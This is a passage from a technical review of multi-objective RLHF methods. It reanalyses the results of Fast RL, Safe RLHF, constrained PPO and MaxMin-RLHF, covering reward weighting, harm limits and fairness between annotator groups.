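In the plots for the three-reward runs, intent ranges from about 0.42 to 0.50, METEOR from 0.10 to 0.22, and BLEU from 0.0015 to 0.004. BLEU is always the lowest because it scores runs of words that match the real reply exactly, and a good reply can easily have none. Strict max-min training would therefore maximise BLEU and ignore the other two rewards.

How close Fast RL came to this depends on its step size, which is unreported. The table shows the weights after 80 updates, one per epoch as in the published algorithm, assuming constant scores of 0.46 for intent, 0.16 for METEOR and 0.003 for BLEU.

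| Step size | Intent | METEOR | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With nearly all the weight on BLEU, the composite reward would be about 0.003, too small to offset the KL penalty, so the policy would stay close to the reference model or drift back towards it. Li and colleagues found that Fast RL's rewards fluctuated less than those of the other methods and credit this to better balance, but a policy that had mostly stopped learning would look just as stable. Fast RL may therefore have worked partly as a form of early stopping, with useful training on intent and METEOR in the first epochs and less and less afterwards. If the code used the plus sign from the paper's pseudocode, the weight would instead have moved to intent. The paper doesn't include a record of the weights, which would show which way they moved.

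Scale could also explain the lower peak with three rewards. If the weights start out equal, adding BLEU cuts the weights on intent and METEOR from a half to a third each, which makes the KL penalty 1.5 times as strong relative to those two rewards. BLEU adds almost nothing to the total reward to offset this.

### GPT-4's choice of replies

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the three methods' replies to 50 conversations. It chose Fast RL's reply in 33 conversations (66%), constrained RL's in 11 (22%) and fixed-weight PPO's in 5 (10%), and chose none in the remaining one.

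*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson intervals for samples this small, because the usual formula makes error bars too narrow. The 95% Wilson interval is 52% to 78% for Fast RL and 4% to 21% for fixed weights, so the choice of conversations is very unlikely to explain the gap. These intervals cover only the sampling of conversations, not how much the result would vary if the models were retrained.

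A bigger problem is that GPT-4 was prompted to choose the "most moderate" reply, although the paper describes the task as choosing the most appropriate one. That wording could favour short, bland replies over better ones.

The two published examples show how weak all the models were. In one, a taxi passenger asks the driver to go a little faster. Fast RL's model replies "Yes, I can", which is clearly the best of the three replies, while the fixed-weight model replies that it has no cars. In the other, someone who eats fish and eggs is asked about vegetables. Fast RL's model replies "No I don't eat anything, but I do eat rice and beans", which contradicts both itself and the conversation.

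### Fine-Grained RLHF as a baseline

For question answering, the fixed-weight baseline is Fine-Grained RLHF, which Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They asked people to mark the errors in an answer, and trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds:

- The relevance model gives each part of a sentence +1, or −1 if it is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
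- The factuality model gives each sentence +1, or −1 if it contains a false or unverifiable claim.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, which it learns from comparisons between answers.

The composite reward adds these up with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The weights are a poor guide to each reward's influence, because the first two rewards count several times in one answer. Three correct sentences add 1.5 for factuality after weighting, while a completeness score of 0.2 adds only 0.06.

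The QA-Feedback dataset contains ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia passages that help to answer them. It has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. T5-large, an older Google model, first learns from 1,000 example answers. Wu and colleagues had people compare its answers after fine-grained training with those of a model trained on a single overall preference reward. In 200 comparisons, the fine-grained model won 61, lost 49 and tied 90.

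### Question answering results

Li and colleagues reran this baseline and trained Fast RL with the same three reward models. In the table, relevance is the share of sentence parts without a detected error, factuality is the share of sentences without a detected error, and completeness is the average score.

| Model | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.469 | 0.793 | 0.225 |
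| Fixed weights | 0.518 | 0.823 | 0.226 |
| Fast RL | 0.518 | 0.822 | 0.243 |

The difference in factuality is negligible, amounting to about three sentences in the whole test set if the 948 answers average three sentences each. The 0.017 gain in completeness is harder to judge, because the paper reports neither the spread of the scores nor any repeated runs for this task.

The original study suggests that a difference this size could easily come from something other than the method. Wu and colleagues trained with the same fixed weights, and completeness rose by 0.192, from −0.053 to 0.139, averaged over three runs. In the rerun it rose by 0.001. The two studies started from different fine-tuned models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is more than ten times Fast RL's gain.

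Wu and colleagues also tried other fixed weights. They changed the weight on relevance and left the other two alone:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

By interpolation between the last two rows, lowering the relevance weight from 0.30 to about 0.28 would raise completeness by 0.017 and reduce relevance by about 0.015. Fast RL raised completeness by the same amount without reducing relevance. If repeated runs confirmed this, Fast RL's trade-off would be very slightly better.

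A higher completeness score also doesn't always mean a better answer. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, completeness rose to 0.742 on the development set because the model copied long stretches of the passages. Li and colleagues' example for Fast RL shows some of the same excess. Asked who first voiced Meg in the cartoon *Family Guy*, the Fast RL model correctly names Lacey Chabert, but adds the episode in which her successor first appears and who sings for the character. The fixed-weight answer is padded too, with two sentences about who Meg is before turning to who voiced her.

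It is also unclear which objective Fast RL treated as the worst. Completeness has the lowest score in the results table, but training scores each part of a sentence +1 or −1. On that scale, a relevance share of 0.518 becomes an average of 0.036, well below completeness. The completeness model's zero point is also arbitrary, so shifting it could change the order again even if the answers stayed the same.

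GPT-4 compared each trained model with the starting model on 50 test questions:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 11 | 28 | 11 |
| Fast RL | 15 | 31 | 4 |

Fast RL probably improved on the starting model. If the two were evenly matched, a split as uneven as 15 to 4 would occur only about 2% of the time. The evidence that it beat fixed weights is weaker. Four extra wins could easily be due to chance. If both methods were equally likely to lose, a gap of seven or more losses would occur about 9% of the time. Asking GPT-4 to compare the two trained models directly would have been more informative.

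### Safety results

The third experiment used LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, and the SafeRLHF dataset. A reward model scored helpfulness and a cost model scored harm. A response counted as safe if its cost was below zero, and as a helpfulness win if the reward model scored it above the starting model's response. The fixed-weight baseline maximised half the helpfulness reward minus half the cost.

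| Measure | Fixed weights | Fast RL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 1.818 | 1.906 |
| Cost | 0.916 | 0.894 |
| Helpfulness wins | 68.75% | 71.27% |
| Safe responses | 44.26% | 44.89% |

Fast RL is ahead on all four measures, but its lead in safety is only 0.63 percentage points. Under both methods, the cost model rated more than half of the responses as unsafe. Li and colleagues don't give the number of test prompts. With separate random samples for the two models, it would take about 48,000 prompts per model to clearly distinguish the safety gap from sampling noise, and about 2,500 per model for the gap in helpfulness wins. Testing both models on the same prompts could reduce these numbers, but it would not show whether another training run would give the same result.

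GPT-4, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared both models with the starting model. Fast RL won 20.5% of comparisons and lost 18.5%, while fixed weights won 17.0% and lost 19.5%. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 prompts. Fast RL would then have 41 wins and 37 losses, and fixed weights 34 and 39. Fast RL's seven extra wins could easily be noise, and neither method clearly beat the starting model.

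According to Li and colleagues, fixed weights did worse because they concentrated on helpfulness and neglected harm. Their results don't support this well, because Fast RL improved mainly on helpfulness. It raised the helpfulness reward by 0.088 compared with fixed weights and lowered the cost by only 0.022.

This pattern is odd given Fast RL's update rule. If harmlessness is the negative of the cost, it scores about −0.9 and helpfulness about 1.9. With a gap of 2.8 and a step size of 0.01, harmlessness would have 94% of the weight after 100 updates. That should have reduced harm a lot and probably made responses less helpful. Perhaps the step size was so small that the weights barely moved, or the code used the wrong sign. The differences may also be noise.

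In the published example, the question is whether it is OK to lie to a therapist. The response from Fast RL's model is no, but it adds the false claim that therapists must report any information shared in a session. Therapists normally have to keep sessions confidential, and the claim could discourage someone from seeking help. Responses from the starting model and the fixed-weight model contain similar false claims about reporting lies.

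### Missing tests

Each experiment compares Fast RL with only one fixed weighting. For dialogue, the paper doesn't report the weights, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues took their fixed weights from the best of ten initial runs. A well-chosen fixed weighting can in principle reach the same policy as max-min training, so beating a single one shows little about the method.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, use a better kind of comparison. They train a set of models with different fixed weights, plot the results as a curve, and check whether one method's curve lies above another's. They do this for helpfulness against harmlessness and, on QA-Feedback, for overall preference against each of the three fine-grained rewards. A similar test for Fast RL would check whether its single result lies above the fixed-weight curve. The training time would have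 been manageable for dialogue, where one run took 8 to 10 hours on a single A100 GPU, so ten weightings would have taken 80 to 100 hours.

Li and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. They also acknowledge that Fast RL cannot tell a good reward model from a bad one. This matters more for max-min training than for fixed weights, because a faulty reward model that scores everything low will get the most weight. Replacing one reward with random low scores would show how much such a model harms the other objectives.

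Measuring the accuracy of the reward models might not solve this problem. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5 models on QA-Feedback using reward models of varying accuracy. The best answers came from training with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. However, the reward models that graded the answers were right only 70% to 78% of the time, so grading errors may explain some of the paradox.

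### Later comparisons

Later studies have tested methods similar to Fast RL, but not Fast RL itself. Lu and Jiang, for example, compared nine algorithms, including a similar one called Smooth Tchebycheff.

Yuan and colleagues tested a rule that also gives more weight to lower-scoring objectives, using helpfulness, correctness and coherence as the rewards. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it reached an overall score of 78.74, compared with 78.92 for equal fixed weights and 57.91 before training. Training on the three rewards raised the score by about 21 points with either weighting method, so the choice between them made little difference.

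*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* includes a kind of baseline missing from the Fast RL experiments: fixed weights that favour accuracy, favour efficiency or balance the objectives. The paper compares its dynamic method, which is not a max-min method, with each of these under three training algorithms. The dynamic method did better on all three measures (accuracy, length and clarity) in four of the nine comparisons and had mixed results in the other five. Its largest gain in accuracy was 0.018.

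## Safe RLHF: a minimum level of safety instead of a minimum over rewards

The dataset in Fast RL's safety experiment came from an earlier project, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which also changes weights during training. Its goal, unlike Fast RL's, is to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a chosen limit.

### A limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harm. The workers also marked each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. Pairs of workers agreed on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

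The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harm comparisons train a *cost model*, $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. The safety labels add a second term to its loss, $-\log\sigma(s\,C(x,y))$, where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. This term pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Zero therefore serves as the threshold between safe and unsafe, while a reward model trained only on comparisons has no meaningful zero.

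Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le b.$$

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still have serious failures. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 meet a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues set the limit $b$ to 0 in their first round of training and lowered it to −3 in the next two, which leaves some margin. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change the constraint itself. HC-RLHF requires safety with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

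### The multiplier as a moving weight

The standard way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a penalty whose size can change:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-b\big)\Big\}.$$

$\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier* that sets how much helpfulness the policy should give up to reduce the average cost by one unit. While $\lambda$ is fixed, the policy trains on an ordinary composite reward, $R - \lambda C$. Dai and colleagues divide this by $1+\lambda$, so helpfulness gets a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and harmlessness, the negative of the cost, gets $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. These weights sum to one, as in Fast RL. The strength of the KL penalty stays the same when the weights change.

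The multiplier responds to a running average of the cost, $\hat C$:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat C_k - b).$$

$\lambda$ grows when the average cost is above the limit and shrinks when the cost is below it. The table shows one cycle with invented costs and the settings from the third round, which were a limit of −3, a starting multiplier of 1 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.04.

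| Updates | Average cost | Multiplier at the end | Weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1–10 | −2 (too harmful) | 1.64 | 0.62 |
| 11–20 | −3 (at the limit) | 1.64 | 0.62 |
| 21–30 | −4 (safer than required) | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Suppose the model can give a full answer with reward 4 and cost 1, or a cautious one with reward 2 and cost −1. At the start, both have a composite reward of 1.5. When the multiplier reaches 1.64, the full answer scores 0.89 and the cautious one 1.38, so training favours the cautious answer. By the end of the cycle, the full answer scores 1.53 and the cautious one 1.51.

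The extra $\lambda_k$ in the update makes a small multiplier slow to recover. If a long safe period had reduced the multiplier to 0.01 and the average cost then rose to 1 above the limit, the multiplier would need about 2,500 updates to return to 1. With the same step size, the mirror descent update, which lacks this factor, would need about 115.

### Seven fixed penalties

To test whether adjusting the multiplier during training helps, Dai and colleagues also trained models on $R - \nu C$ with a fixed penalty $\nu$ of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Penalties of 0.5 or less made the answers more helpful but less harmless, and penalties of 5 or more did the opposite. Penalties of 1 and 2 balanced the two goals better, but Safe RLHF still did better than either of those models.

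This is a stronger test than Fast RL's comparison with a single fixed weighting, but it leaves gaps between the penalties tested. A penalty of 1 puts 50% of the weight on harmlessness, 2 puts 67% and 5 puts 83%, and a value in between might have matched Safe RLHF. The fixed-penalty formula also doesn't divide by $1+\nu$, so at $\nu = 100$ the composite reward is much larger relative to the KL penalty. That may have contributed to the poor results at the top of the range.

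The main results come from three rounds of training, each with new data. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. According to human judges, the final model gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's ratings gave gains of 245 and 268. Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. The new data and the separate labels may account for much of these large improvements, since only the experiment with fixed penalties isolates the effect of the multiplier.

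### Harm limits in 2026

Alpaca-7B is several generations old, but researchers still use the method with newer models. They often state limits as rates, which are easier to interpret than a cost model's units. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small Alibaba model that reads text and images, under two limits: it could give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful prompts and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. Han used GRPO, modified so that its normalisation did not cancel the multipliers.

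The trained model gave harmful answers to 4.8% of 1,037 new adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs, compared with 8.9% after standard GRPO without limits. Refusals of 100 harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful answers to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the harmless requests, so the main benefit of training was more selective refusal.

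Han also compared different limits and fixed multipliers, using another scorer. The table shows one run of 80 steps for each setting.

| Harm limit | What the multiplier did | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | stayed at 0 | 12.2% |
| 20% | peaked at 0.98, back to 0 by step 53 | 12.0% |
| 10% | rose to 2.0, then fell to 1.4 | 7.6% |
| 5% | still rising at the end | 6.5% |
| None | fixed at 2 | 8.1% |
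| None | fixed at 1.42 | 12.0% |

Fixing the multiplier at its peak worked about as well as the 10% limit, while fixing it near its final value barely helped. In the idealised theory, training to the optimum with the final multiplier should produce the same policy as the limit, but 80 steps may be too few to reach the optimum. In that case, the multiplier's early peak would have sped up learning. Over three runs, the 10% limit reduced harmful answers from 11.0% to 7.5% on average, but in one run the rate fell only from 10.0% to 9.8%.

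Limits can also stop an easy reward from taking over. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models to give short answers to GSM8K problems, with limits on how often those answers could be wrong or badly formatted. Their 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of the problems right with 257 tokens on average. With GDPO, another GRPO-based method for several rewards, answers averaged 127 tokens but only 76.8% were right.

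### A threshold for each reward

Moskovitz and colleagues use limits to stop training from pushing a reward too high. Their method was the constrained baseline in Fast RL's dialogue experiment. They set each reward's threshold at its *proxy point*, the level beyond which the evaluation score starts to fall. The thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

Their two best methods keep the policy as close as possible to the reference model while meeting the thresholds:

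$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\ge\theta_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

One method, μ-PPO, uses this version. The other, ξ-PPO, replaces the inequality with $J_k(\pi)=\theta_k$, so each reward has to equal its threshold. Its multipliers can be negative, which lets training lower a reward that exceeds its threshold. Neither Safe RLHF nor max-min training can do this, because their weights are never negative.

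Both methods had better evaluation scores than PPO with tuned fixed weights, and ξ-PPO's final score was slightly higher. With μ-PPO, intent kept rising past its threshold, which may explain the difference. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered the thresholds by 10%, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. Raising them by 10% led to over-optimisation.

To find the thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained models on each reward separately and recorded both rewards and the evaluation score during training. They then fitted a surface to these measurements and used the reward values at its highest point as thresholds. These worked better than thresholds found for one reward at a time, because the rewards are correlated. The whole procedure took ten runs, as many as the search for fixed weights.

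They also searched for thresholds within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead algorithm. With two rewards, it keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. It trains the policy towards each pair, measures the evaluation score, and replaces the worst pair with one on the opposite side of the other two. This took about twice as long as an ordinary run, but needed no trial runs. The search sometimes stopped at a pair that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and it may be harder with more rewards. Both searches need repeated access to the evaluation score, which for a real assistant could mean collecting human ratings throughout training.

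### How limits differ from max-min

Max-min can itself be written as a problem with limits:

$$\max_{\pi,\,t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\ge t \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Giving each limit a multiplier $\lambda_k$ turns this into

$$t+\sum_k\lambda_k\,(J_k-t) = \sum_k\lambda_k J_k + t\Big(1-\sum_k\lambda_k\Big).$$

At the solution, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $t$ is zero, so the multipliers sum to one, and they are the adversary's weights from the max-min game. Both approaches therefore use Lagrange multipliers, but max-min applies one limit to every objective and raises it as far as possible, while Safe RLHF uses a limit that the developer chose for one objective.

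Unlike the shared limit in max-min, a limit on harmlessness alone doesn't require a common scale. The developer needs to know what a harmlessness score of 0.50 means, but not whether it is as good as a helpfulness score of 0.50. The three imaginary models from the start had harmlessness scores of 0.30 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C. If the developer requires at least 0.50 and then maximises the average of factuality and helpfulness, the choice is B. Adding 0.4 to every harmlessness score changed the max-min choice, but here the developer can add 0.4 to the limit too, and the choice is still B.

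A limit also gives safety priority. Suppose one model scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.6 for both. Max-min treats the two rewards equally, so it selects the second model, whose lowest score is 0.6 rather than 0.4. A developer who requires a harmlessness score of at least 0.8 has to choose the first, however much more helpful the second is. A limit is usually closer to what a developer wants for serious harms, but max-min may be more natural for balancing factuality and completeness, since neither clearly comes first.

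The developer also has to decide which objective to constrain. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the usual roles by maximising safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. In a test where the policy chose between two candidate answers, the average safety score on the training data rose from −1.90 to −1.60. Helpfulness rose from −0.89 to −0.65, which was almost exactly the required minimum. If more helpfulness would reduce safety, a policy trained this way will be only as helpful as the minimum requires.

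### Impossible limits and oscillating multipliers

Max-min always has a best available answer, even if it is a bad one, but a developer can set a limit that no policy can meet. Li and colleagues, whose optimistic update reduces circling, rule this out in their proofs by assuming that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. Without such a policy, the multiplier may never stop growing. With the settings from the earlier table and an average cost stuck at 1 above the limit, Safe RLHF's multiplier would reach 4.4 after 20 updates and 18 after 25. Harmlessness would then have 95% of the weight, and helpfulness would hardly affect training.

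A biased scorer can make a reasonable limit impossible to meet. If a scorer overstates a rate by $b_s$, a limit of $\varepsilon$ on its scores is a limit of $\varepsilon - b_s$ on the true rate. Han's scorer put the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18%, when the true rate was 2%, so the 10% limit on refusals became a limit of −6%. The multiplier for that limit kept rising and discouraged refusals, which worked against the limit on harm, and harmful answers fell only to 7.6%. The 4.8% result came after Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled responses. Errors in the other direction leave a limit with no effect. When Han deliberately shrank the scores without changing their order, the multiplier fell to zero and harmful answers stayed at about 12%.

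Even when a limit is achievable, the multiplier can oscillate around the right value. In an example from Li and colleagues, one response has a helpfulness reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the other has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. If average safety must be at least zero, the model can give the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference model itself.

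The right multiplier is exactly 1, which makes the two composite rewards equal. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the best policy gives the unsafe response 76% of the time for a multiplier of 0.9 and 5% of the time for a multiplier of 1.1. In Li and colleagues' simulation, optimistic updates converged but ordinary updates never did. Moskovitz and colleagues saw large swings in a real run, and warn that averaging several runs can hide them.

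Delays in the multiplier's response make this worse. Moskovitz and colleagues used little momentum in the multiplier updates, because more momentum kept the multipliers high for too long after the policy had met a threshold. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that the smooth function that keeps ξ-PPO's multipliers between −1 and 1 caused a similar delay, and replaced the function with a simple cut-off.

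*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids a moving multiplier altogether. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C]-b\big).$$

In the two-response example, any penalty of 1 or more would give the right policy, so the developer no longer needs to find the exact value. The penalty still switches on and off at the limit, so a policy trained with large steps can keep crossing it.

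## MaxMin-RLHF: protecting groups of people who disagree

The methods so far assume that people broadly agree on what makes a response good, but people often disagree. For example, a beginner and a specialist can want opposite things from the same explanation. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF gives each group its own reward model and applies the max-min objective to the groups.

### The limits of a single reward model

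Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to all the annotators' comparisons. The reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

Suppose 80% of the data comes from a group that picks plain explanations over technical ones 90% of the time, and the other 20% comes from a group that picks plain explanations only 10% of the time. Plain explanations then win 74% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores them about 1.05 higher than technical ones. The right difference would be +2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority, so the learned difference is too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority. If the reference model writes each kind half the time and the KL coefficient is 0.5, the trained policy writes technical explanations 11% of the time. A policy trained for the minority alone would write them 99% of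 the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove an impossibility result that puts a lower bound on this kind of loss. They define a group's *alignment gap* as the reward, after the KL penalty, that the group loses because the policy was trained on the pooled reward model instead of the group's own. The bound is higher for groups with more distinctive preferences and for groups with a smaller share of the data. In the example, the pooled prediction is off by 0.16 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority. Each error is the distance between the two groups' preferences, 0.8, times the other group's share. The bound also rises as the KL penalty gets weaker, because the policy then optimises the wrong reward more strongly.

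Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions won't close the gap, since the proof already assumes unlimited data. The proof also assumes that scores are a linear function of fixed features. Its last step, as published, omits a square, so the printed limit is larger than the argument supports, but the same factors matter.

"Impossibility" is a slightly misleading name. If two groups want opposite things and the model can't tell them apart, no single policy can give both what they want, however many reward models the developer trains, and max-min can only change how the loss is divided between them.

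### Clustering the annotators and switching between groups

Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to, so MaxMin-RLHF first infers the groups using expectation-maximisation. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's recorded choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps. The developer has to choose the number of groups.

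Small differences in how well the reward models predict each choice are enough to assign an annotator to a group if the annotator has made many choices. If one reward model gives each recorded choice a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.4, 20 choices are about 70,000 times more probable under the first model. For two choices the ratio is only about 3, so the algorithm can easily put annotators who have made few choices in the wrong group.

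Training the policy then repeats three steps:

1. Measure the current policy's average reward for each group.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Make a PPO update using only that group's reward model, minus the KL penalty.

This is a hard switch, unlike the gradual weight update in Fast RL. If two groups' rewards are 0.50 and 0.48, the whole update goes to the second group, while a mirror descent update with a step size of 1 would only shift equal weights to 0.495 and 0.505. A hard switch has no memory, so it reacts immediately when a different group falls behind. But when groups are nearly tied, measurement noise determines which one gets the update, and PPO's critic has to predict a different group's reward after every switch. Over many small updates, the switching can still average out to roughly a steady weighting.

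Finding the worst-off group also requires a common scale. The published algorithm compares the groups' average rewards directly, even though their zero points are arbitrary. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) fix the zero points by assuming that every reward has the same average under a baseline policy. The remaining differences in scale depend partly on how consistently each group's members choose.

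### Results with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. In their simulated preference data, 80% came from a majority that preferred positive reviews and 20% from a minority that preferred short ones. With a single reward model, the reviews became very positive but longer than the minority wanted. With MaxMin-RLHF, they were both positive and short. This was an easy test because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfied both groups.

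The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and groups with opposite tastes. In the P1 data, one group wanted answers a primary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. P2 set concise answers against very informative ones, and P3 set friendly, funny answers against unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. After four rounds of clustering, every simulated user was in the right group, though such opposite instructions probably made the groups easy to separate.

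The table shows how the single reward model performed as the data became less balanced. The accuracy columns give the share of each group's comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly. The win rates show how often GPT-4, judging by a group's stated taste, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

| Method and data ratio | P1 accuracy, majority | P1 accuracy, minority | P3 wins, friendly | P3 wins, unfriendly |
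|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 55.85% | 52.62% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 55.56% | 48.89% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 58.06% | 46.67% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 56.00% | 45.00% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 57.78% | 55.56% |

At 10:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin toss because it had learned the majority's preferences. The policy trained on the 10:1 data for P3 also lost to the original model by the unfriendly group's standard. MaxMin-RLHF won more than half of its comparisons by each group's standard, though the single-reward policy at 6:1 did slightly better for the friendly group.

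The comparison with the single reward at 10:1 overstates the benefit of max-min. Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward at 1:1. MaxMin-RLHF then leads in P3 by 1.9 points for one group and 2.9 for the other, and in P1 and P2 by 0.8 to 8.0 points for both groups. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, but leading in all six comparisons is some evidence of a real gain.

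GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, so the results also don't measure how humans would judge the answers. It is unclear how one policy pleased both P3 groups. It may have alternated between friendly and unfriendly answers, or improved in ways that both groups valued.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

In Group Robust Preference Optimization, Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to each prompt to identify whom the model is answering. They train on the comparisons with a version of the DPO loss.

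Let $x_g$ be a prompt with the name of group $g$ added. The method measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one:

$$h_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_g)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_g)}.$$

A group's loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$ over its comparisons, written $L_g(\pi)$. It falls as the model becomes better at ranking that group's preferred responses first. The objective is

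$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\alpha\in\Delta}\ \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi),$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ follow the same multiplicative update as in Group DRO.

The algorithm draws comparisons in proportion to group size, then divides each comparison's contribution by the number of comparisons from its group. A group with 309 comparisons is drawn less than half as often as one with 712, but each of its comparisons counts 2.3 times as much. Small groups therefore start without a disadvantage, and the group weights can respond to how hard each group is to learn.

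At the start of training, $h_\pi$ is zero and every group's loss is about 0.69, but the lowest loss a group can reach depends on how consistent its choices are. A group that splits 90 to 10 on every question can reach a loss of about 0.33, while one that splits 60 to 40 can't get below about 0.67. Even when the model has learned all it can about both groups, the less consistent one keeps gaining weight. Starting from equal weights, with a step size of 0.01, it would have about 97% of the weight after 1,000 updates.

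Ramesh and colleagues first tested the robust method on simulated groups, comparing it with baselines that included fixed weights correcting only for group size. The fixed weights did almost as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size, but the robust method had a clearly lower worst-group loss when one group was also harder to learn. In some settings, though, a version using a squared loss overfitted. It lowered the worst group's loss but chose worse actions than ordinary training did.

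They then used the squared-loss version to train Google's small Gemma-2B model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, this gave a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary training, and the gap between countries shrank. The paper shows these results only as plots. The weights moved towards the two countries where the model started out least accurate. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five. Correcting for group size alone would therefore not have helped Japan, but the experiment didn't test this.

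The survey data also shows how averaging can still hide disagreement within a group. The preferred response to each question was the country's most popular answer, so people who disagreed with that answer had no influence on it.

### The case for the worst-off group

The egalitarian argument for max-min is stronger when the rewards represent groups of people than when they represent qualities of a response. A user may accept a slightly less complete answer in return for a more accurate one, but gains nothing from better answers for another group when their own group's answers are poor. An average treats both trade-offs the same way. As *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out, a utilitarian sum is the same whether half the population has welfare 1 and the other half has 0, or everyone has 0.5.

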